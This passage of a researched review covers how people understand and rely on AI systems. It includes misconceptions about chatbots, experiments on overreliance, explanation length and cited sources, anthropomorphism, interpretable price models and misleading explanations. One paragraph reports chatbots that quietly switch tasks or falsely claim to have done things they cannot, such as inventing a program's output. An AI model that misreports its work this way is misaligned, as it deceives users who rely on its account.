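The answer that Searchlight counted as correct can also mislead. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) agrees that language models predict the next token but argues that this is a poor description of a whole product. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicts one token at a time, but some of the tokens form database queries, and the system adds the results to the model's input. A person who thinks chatbots are "just autocomplete" would have no reason to expect the higher score.

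Lin describes several other ways people underestimate models. A model learns a range of possible continuations, but some people think it can produce only "the average of the internet". Bland answers usually come from the developer's choices, such as settings that favour the most probable words. Most of what models write recombines patterns from many sources, but other people think they just copy their training data. Models do sometimes reproduce famous passages word for word.

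People overestimate chatbots when they assume that a fluent one has beliefs and intentions like a person's, or that it learns from every conversation and remembers everything they have told it. The second assumption confuses three kinds of memory. A model's weights hold a compressed, incomplete trace of its training data and don't change during ordinary use. The context holds the current conversation and whatever the software adds to it. External storage holds data such as user profiles and documents, and the software can copy parts of it into the context. Fixed weights don't mean that a chatbot remembers nothing, since the company may keep a profile of each user.

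If a bank connects a chatbot to its collection of help articles, the chatbot looks things up in a database before it writes. The same model without that connection doesn't. So the database answer, which 45% of respondents chose, is partly right about some products and wrong about others.

Lin offers no data on how common each error is, and the surveys don't fill this gap because they rarely test whether people underestimate AI. A high opinion of AI isn't always an error. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) found that 49% of Americans who use language models think the models are smarter than they are themselves, which may well be true for many tasks. Some of Lin's corrections also rest on philosophical positions, such as the view that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, and a pollster couldn't simply mark people wrong for disagreeing.

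### Whether teaching the mechanism helps

A short practical exercise in a Finnish classroom changed how students explained a model's mistakes. Pope and Tedre (2026) built a website, described in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, where students can train a very small language model on their own laptops. One version of the model has 4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that include a network's weights. A student picks a collection of text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and starts the training. The model produces random characters at first, but usually something like coherent text within minutes.

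First-year students in an introductory computing course used the site for a homework task. They explained in their own words, before and after the task, how and why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text. Pope and Tedre sorted 162 pairs of answers into categories. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had failed to search the web properly or had mistranslated from English to Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

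The change is large for one week's homework, and the students wrote their own answers, so they couldn't pick a likely option from a list. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. Pope and Tedre also did not retest the students months later, or check whether they used chatbots differently or became better at spotting false answers.

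It's also unclear how far the new explanations apply to commercial chatbots, and students may have applied them too widely. After the exercise, students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. This explains well why a tiny model trained for ten minutes writes nonsense, but it is a much weaker explanation of why ChatGPT invents a court case, since its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text. Many chatbots can also search the web, which the classroom model can't, and a failed search sometimes causes a bad answer.

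Short lessons can easily have this effect. A video script in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tells viewers that language models "simply predict what word comes next". That corrects the database idea, but a viewer who takes "simply" literally could adopt the "just autocomplete" view that Lin criticises. A lesson on what a particular product adds to its model, such as web search and stored user profiles, might help users more.

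### Wrong beliefs and wrong answers

*How do people think AI works?* warns that people who imagine a chatbot looking up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. This is plausible, but Searchlight's questions about how AI works can't show it, because they didn't record what people did with a chatbot's answers. The same survey also gives a reason for caution about this claim, since at least 23% of respondents were wrong about how a chatbot answers but still knew that chatbots make things up. That is the minimum overlap between the 72% who were wrong about the process and the 51% who knew that "hallucination" means an AI making things up.

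People can learn from experience that chatbots make mistakes without learning why. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, for example, may conclude that the database is bad. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans have used AI to research topics they are curious about, although trust in AI remains low.

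A roughly correct belief about how a chatbot works doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The students in the Copilot interviews were nearly right about how it worked and knew they should check important facts. Yet most felt no need to open the web pages Copilot cited, because seeing a citation was enough to reassure them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and, during the interview, opened a cited page that seemed reliable because its address ended in .org.uk. The page was about a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "sage and thyme" as a memory aid. The student was confused but still thought the drawbacks Copilot had listed were correct because they sounded logical. Only then did the student begin to wonder whether they were true. Nobody in the study checked whether the student would have acted on them. To measure that, researchers have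 to give people answers known to be wrong and record how many accept them.

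## Experiments on people who see only a system's answers

Someone whose bread has failed to rise asks a chatbot why and gets four paragraphs about yeast, salt and water temperature. They can't check the chemistry, so they judge the answer by its fluency, detail and confident tone. If the next loaf rises, they may conclude that the chatbot knows about baking, and perhaps about cooking in general. If the chatbot later recommends a cookbook that doesn't exist, they may say it lied.

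These inferences work fairly well on people. A person who knows nothing about yeast would struggle to write four paragraphs about it, good bakers can usually cook, and people who make up nonexistent books usually have a motive. But training makes a language model fluent on nearly every subject, including those where its answers are poor, and a model with one ability may lack others that usually accompany it in people. Researchers can test these inferences by showing people answers of known accuracy and recording what they believe or do next.

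### Fluent and long answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. The model's confidence is a probability that researchers can calculate but users don't normally see. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model gives to the option it picks, relative to the other options. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 paid participants each read 40 of these answers, along with the models' explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

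One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, but participants' confidence after reading the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%, so very little of the information in the models' outputs about which answers were shaky reached the readers.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because that measure doesn't depend on how many answers are correct.

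In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Bare statements gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare statements. Different participants saw the same question with different explanations, so this is good evidence that length itself raises confidence. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with bare statements.

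Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them.

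### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A person can doubt an answer and still use it, so other researchers have measured overreliance directly, by counting how often people accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Its first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up giving the same wrong answer. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant believed it until they checked a source.

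The main experiment had 308 participants and a fictional AI system called Theta. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers wrote Theta's responses in advance with the help of real chatbots. Half were wrong, half came with a supporting explanation, and half came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once, randomly assigned to the questions. The explanations gave reasons for believing the answer but did not necessarily describe how a system had produced it. The table gives the share of cases in which participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

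| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the system's answers accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. Adding an explanation made them accept both more often. Adding sources instead of an explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

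Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones might well have led to worse answers.

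Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. But Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, so the difference might have come from the three questions themselves.

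A later experiment with 604 people removed this doubt. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, added contradictions to half of Theta's responses, and acceptance fell from 85% to 62%. They added them to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a reader who rejected every contradictory response would have rejected right answers too. Contradictions are a useful warning only if they occur more often in wrong answers. They did in the earlier experiment, where none of the explanations for right answers contained one.

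### From one answer to other questions

People who have seen a system answer one question form expectations about how it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

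For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that a small language model called BERT could learn to predict. BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Its predictions also suggest that people, much like a teacher judging a pupil, lower their expectations for a hard question when the system fails an easy one, but barely change them when it passes.

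Language models can break this pattern. Llama-2, an open-weight model from 2023, correctly tracked which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. Such gaps can make a stronger model less useful. For example, a user who realises that a model can do only arithmetic might give it 100 arithmetic problems, and it would get them all right. A stronger model might also be able to do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who saw it solve a hard problem might assume it could do all mathematics and give it 100 problems of each type. It would get 100 of the 300 wrong, even though it can do everything the weaker model can.

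Vafa and colleagues checked whether this happened with eight real models. If b is the probability a person gives to the model answering correctly, the person scores b when it does and α(1 − b) when it doesn't, where α is the weight given to mistakes. The researchers scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model when they are at least 50% sure of it, and 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious.

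The second result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. That threshold puts so much weight on mistakes that the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The scores imply that people would have given every model, good or bad, a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it then got wrong. These beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, since nobody asked people about each model. The study is good evidence that people did not foresee the models' mistakes, but not that GPT-4's mistakes were much harder to foresee than the other models'.

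All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones, so it isn't known whether newer models fit people's expectations better. There are some signs that odd gaps in ability persist. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a coding agent that built an otherwise sophisticated chess website but filled it with invalid endgames, though it says a later release might fix this fault. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model with high average quality can still be hard to use well if users can't tell where it is weak. People may not expect such gaps. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) assumed that an AI's different abilities went together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

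Experience with clear feedback seems to help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia matches in which 23 experienced players had AI teammates and could mute any that answered badly. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the humans immediately asked to mute the AI. A single mistake is weak evidence that an AI is unreliable, but muting worked well overall. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have.

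### Treating a system as if it had intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a complex system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its parts and the laws that govern them. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the system is for. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its wants, given its beliefs.

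In one of Dennett's examples, a person playing against a chess computer can't follow its electronics, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. The prediction is good whether or not the computer really wants anything. This approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicts well when a system's behaviour is organised around a goal and the observer knows both the goal and what information the system has. It fails when the system breaks down or the observer is wrong about the goal.

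A user who assumes that a chatbot wants to help will correctly predict that it will write a polite apology letter on request. The same assumption would not lead the user to expect the invented cookbook, because a helpful person who didn't know of a suitable book would say so. The design stance accounts for the cookbook better, because a system built to produce plausible text can easily produce a plausible title.

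In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices in a series of problems and predicted what GPT-4o would choose. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Another 300 people predicted other people's choices and were substantially more accurate. Both groups relied on their own preferences to a similar extent, but this worked better for predicting humans.

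Psychologists say people have this habit because they explain an unfamiliar agent with whatever knowledge comes most easily to mind, and they know most about themselves. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about human-level AI, applies this explanation to language models and adds that experts are prone to the habit too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AI differs from other things people treat as human because people also act on its advice and judge that advice much as they would a person's.

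Interviews suggest that people with different backgrounds take different stances towards the same behaviour. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsense. Those with a background in computer science or long experience of language models took the nonsense as an error, while novices took it as something the model had done of its own accord. After such responses, an assistant that had seemed soothing and polite could seem like an obscure alien or a possibly hostile human. With 20 interviews and no random assignment, Rapp and colleagues can't show that technical knowledge made the difference, because people who choose to study computers may differ from others in many ways.

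Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three five-minute videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and a third presented them as companions. These correspond to Dennett's three stances. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

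The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and those of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, while bodily capacities stayed close to 1. Even the people who watched the companion video mostly denied that a language model had feelings. They also reported less trust in its outputs than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), so people who attribute more of a mind to a system don't necessarily trust it more.

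Nine months later, the experiment with planted contradictions used the same videos. The companion video again raised the ratings, but it made no clear difference to how often people accepted Theta's answers, which was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. The machine video did reduce acceptance of contradictory responses, to 57% against 62% for all participants. A short message can evidently change what people think a chatbot is without much changing how they use its answers, at least on trivia questions a few minutes later.

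### What changes when errors become rare

Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than a current chatbot would be on similar questions. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, notes that OpenAI reported significantly fewer of them with GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers made errors common so that participants would encounter them. If Theta had been wrong only 1% of the time, 92% of participants would have seen no errors in their eight answers, and the experiment would have revealed almost nothing about overreliance.

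But the best habits depend on how often the system is wrong. If people kept reacting to Theta as the table shows, and Theta were right half the time, they would answer 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with sources and explanations. If Theta were right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69% and 74%. The explanations would then help, because the extra trust would mostly go to right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right. People would probably react differently to a more accurate system, so these figures show only the direction of the change.

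Checking also takes more time per error found as errors become rarer. Someone who asks 1,000 questions a year and spends two minutes checking each answer uses about 33 hours. That is 20 minutes per error if 10% of the answers are wrong, and more than three hours if 1% are. At the lower rate, it is reasonable to trust answers about recipes by default, and telling people to verify everything is poor advice. Three hours may still be worth spending to catch a wrong dose of medicine.

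Doubting a system too much is also harmful, and becomes more so as the system improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, but let a wrong one mislead them in only 1.7%. They were particularly stubborn when one of their two AI teammates repeated their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

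Fewer errors don't guarantee less harm, because people may start using a more reliable system for riskier tasks. If a system makes 100 errors a year and the user catches half, 50 get through. If it improves to ten errors a year and the user stops checking, all ten get through, which is still a clear improvement if the questions stay the same. But after hundreds of good answers, the user may move on from recipes to tax returns, where ten undetected errors could easily do more harm than 50 in recipes.

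Users also have fewer chances to learn where a system fails, and they may not notice the chances they get. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for something it could not do. Sometimes the chatbot refused or qualified its answer, which alerted the user to the limit. At other times it redirected the user to a different task, attempted the original one without mentioning any problem, or falsely reported having done it. A user who asks the chatbot to run a program and gets an invented result may count that as another success.

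Fifteen-minute experiments are too short to show this process. Kim and colleagues' participants earned $3.75, faced no penalty for being wrong, and were told not to search the web themselves. The setting also affected how much people checked. They opened sources in 64% of cases when a researcher watched them on a video call, but in only 26% when they worked alone online. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that explanations and contradictions affect people's judgement. To find out how often people are misled in ordinary use, researchers would have to follow them for months. The system would have to be nearly always right, and the questions would have to be ones where a mistake has consequences for the person asking.

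## Experiments on people who are shown how a predictive model works

A formula that prices apartments by counting bathrooms will overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone who can read the formula could predict this error. To test whether people notice such errors, researchers show some participants how a model works, hide this from others, and compare the two groups' decisions.

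### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people in the United States. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model was

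price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The longer version had eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. All participants saw these eight facts about each apartment and the model's prediction, but only some saw the formula and its numbers. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

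In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the short formula prices it at $1,516,000. The formula would price it at $816,000 with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000.

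The table gives the effect sizes in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. Each effect size is a published test statistic t multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For example, when participants in the first experiment guessed the model's predictions, t was 12.06 and the groups had 248 and 750 people, so the effect size is 0.88. A dash means the experiment had no such comparison.

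| Effect of showing the formula | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's predictions (short visible formula against all other versions) | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | – | – |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments (short visible formula against long hidden one) | 0.06, no clear difference | 0.06, no clear difference | 0.09, no clear difference | – |
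| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (visible against hidden) | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01, no clear difference | 0.37 worse |

An effect of 0.88 means that if one person from each group guessed the model's prediction, the one who had seen the short formula would be closer about 73% of the time. People who saw the long formula, with all eight numbers, were worse at guessing the predictions than everyone else, by 0.58 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second.

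Seeing the short formula did not make people follow the model more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the ten ordinary apartments, the short formula missed the real price by about $178,000 on average, and people who adjusted its predictions missed by more. In the first experiment, participants who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those from whom the long formula was hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates differed from its predictions by just as much.

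People who had a model did better than people who had none by about 1.1 standard deviations on ordinary apartments. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the prediction rather than from knowing how the model made it.

With the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The effect is modest. If one person from each group were paired at random, the person who had seen the formula would correct the price less about 55% to 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But it is the opposite of what people expect from transparency, and it appeared in three of the four experiments. Unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain it, because the second experiment divided all prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

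Nobody knows the right price for an apartment that doesn't exist, so "correcting" here means moving away from a prediction that is plainly too high. Results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the short formula priced it at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people who didn't, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

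### Why a notice removed most of the harm

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. A screen full of coefficients might have distracted people from the apartment itself, or people might have moved their estimates towards a number already on the screen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess about the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate of the price. People who knew the short formula had correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. People who couldn't see a formula apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which gave them a better starting point for estimating the price.

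In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer did any harm. Either cause could explain this, because participants had already looked at each apartment and had their own estimate as an anchor.

The fourth experiment left out the guess about the model, so it could no longer act as an anchor, and the harm from seeing the formula came back. Half of the participants also saw a red notice above the odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The notice moved estimates away from the model's prediction by about a third of a standard deviation. For the 726-square-foot apartment, it removed the gap between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. For a stranger apartment, with three bathrooms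 in 350 square feet, the gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.16. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the result doesn't prove that the notice removed all the harm in that case.

People who had seen the formula corrected the price once a notice pointed out the bathrooms, so they evidently knew that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth $350,000. They had probably overlooked the bathrooms or not stopped to think about them. The notice may also have worked partly as a hint, since a request to take the layout into account suggests that the model had failed to do so. A neutral notice that only repeated the number of rooms would have been a cleaner test of attention.

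Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to flag unusual cases, which can be done without showing anyone how the original model works. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the formula until people request it. The visible formula hindered people who were pricing apartments one after another, but it helped the researchers find the model's weak points. They saw the large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the odd apartments to exploit it.

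The participants were not estate agents, and each earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so wrong answers did not reduce their pay. A professional valuer would probably look at the rooms before looking at the model's coefficients.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who have just read a formula or an explanation may also feel that they understand more than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this feeling with everyday objects. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items. Their ratings of their own understanding were lower after they tried to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than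 for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just a general tendency to overrate one's knowledge.

One proposed cause of the illusion of understanding is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not to learn about short-range radio waves. Once they can pair the devices, they may feel that they know how the connection works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

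In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people reading explanations of an AI model. They ran a moderated study with 40 participants and an online study with 107. The participants had no technical training. They used a spreadsheet-like interface that showed SHAP attributions for individual predictions, and tried to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

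Explanations in plain language don't necessarily help people understand what a system can do. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether written explanations help people find the limits of a system that answers questions about images. Participants struggled to use the explanations to judge accurately what the system could do, even in a simple case.

These results are a problem for any study that asks people whether an explanation helped them understand. People may give a high rating because they understood the explanation, or only because they have not yet had to use it.

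### What readers add to an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people draw wrong conclusions from correct explanations. They interviewed nine people, for 70 to 90 minutes each, who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at a neural network's decision about an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. The network used six facts about Alex and gave a score of 31.

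Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation listing the smallest changes that would have produced a better result, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked four questions and told participants to use only the information in front of them, which was never enough to answer all four.

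| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts affected the score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a particular fact raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants usually found the answer if it was in the explanation, but they rarely said when it was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and used it to produce an answer. Four of the nine assumed that a feature attribution shows what would happen if Alex's values changed. One of them looked at three facts that had lowered the score and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

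The invented lender shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Its refused applicant had missed three payments, compared with one for a typical applicant, and had spent two years in the job, compared with five. Both differences counted against the applicant, so a chart would show two bars pointing the same way, and a reader who applied the participant's rule would try to increase both values. Another year in the job would secure the loan, but another missed payment would raise the estimated risk of default from 45% to 65%.

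The bars show that both values hurt the applicant, but not that one is too high and the other too low. Nobody would deliberately miss a payment to get a loan, because everyone already knows that missed payments count against an applicant. Misreading the direction is more dangerous for a feature like the number of existing loans, where people have no strong expectation. One participant described Alex's number of loans as at the peak of its curve, meaning that either more or fewer loans would have lowered the score.

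Participants misread the other explanations in similar ways. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of importance. One said that the rate of on-time payments "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". In the invented lender's formula, missed payments have the steeper line, at 0.8 per payment against 0.3 per year in the job. But an applicant with one missed payment, the same number as the typical applicant, and no time in the job loses nothing for the payment and 1.5 for the job, so the factor with the flatter line accounts for the whole difference between the two applicants. Seven of the nine participants also assumed that whatever appeared in the counterfactual was the most important factor.

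Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". They borrow the idea from software engineering, where a simplified description of a program leaks if people can use it correctly only when they know the details it was supposed to hide. An explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another. Even people with technical training can misuse these tools, as earlier researchers found with data scientists.

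### Repairing a misreading

In the next part of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. The dashboard did not reliably correct their mistakes. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the facts by looking at the curves, then saw that the feature attribution gave a similar ranking and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another found the feature attribution confusing and ignored it.

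A chatbot that picked the right explanation for each question did no better. One participant read the chatbot's feature attribution and still believed that a counterfactual shows which factors are important. The chatbot had answered the question without explaining why the participant's own method was wrong, so they had no reason to drop it.

Xuan and colleagues then changed the chatbot. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the new version first explains why it can't, then shows an explanation that can. For example, it might first say that a curve shows how the score responds to changes in one fact, not how much that fact contributed. The design follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers a replacement.

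They tested this online with 316 people. A third saw an explanation with a brief note about what it communicates. Another third could also question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show. The rest had the full version of the chatbot, which also supplied a suitable explanation. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

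| Explanation | Brief note only | Chatbot that states the limits | Chatbot that also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also raised accuracy on the questions that the explanation did settle, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature attributions, so participants weren't improving on the six unanswerable questions just by answering "cannot tell" every time. They had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, though they still got more than a third of the unanswerable ones wrong.

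The experiment did not include the ordinary chatbot that supplies a suitable explanation without pointing out the mistake, so the evidence that this approach fails comes from nine interviews. People in the chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, which may explain some of their gain. The test followed immediately, so nobody knows how long the lesson lasts.

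Participants' own ratings did not reflect most of the improvement. People who had used the full chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people who had only the note did, although they were more than twice as good at recognising what the explanations left out. With feature attributions, people whose chatbot only stated the limits knew what was missing from the chart, and they rated the explanation as less detailed than the note-only group did after seeing the same type of chart.

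### Details and captions that raise trust

Extra information can also make a bad model look good. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the US bar exam. It used only race and gender, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was high, at 93.7%, because most candidates pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been more accurate, at 94.8%.

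In the study, which appeared in July, 83 participants each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

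People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. They averaged 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, against 16.8 for the group that saw the least, and were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

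The results for fairness are weaker, because the groups were small and their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Some of the added details helped to hide the pattern. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. The researchers also deliberately left out a chart of feature importance, which would have exposed the model at once. The study shows that a selection of true facts can mislead people, but it does not separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the amount of information.

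Well-written text can raise trust in a similar way. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for seven charts that explain predictions or models, on topics including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The 128 participants saw each chart both with and without its caption, and half saw the captioned versions first. Each time, they used a five-point scale to rate one statement about understanding how the model works and another about trusting its prediction.

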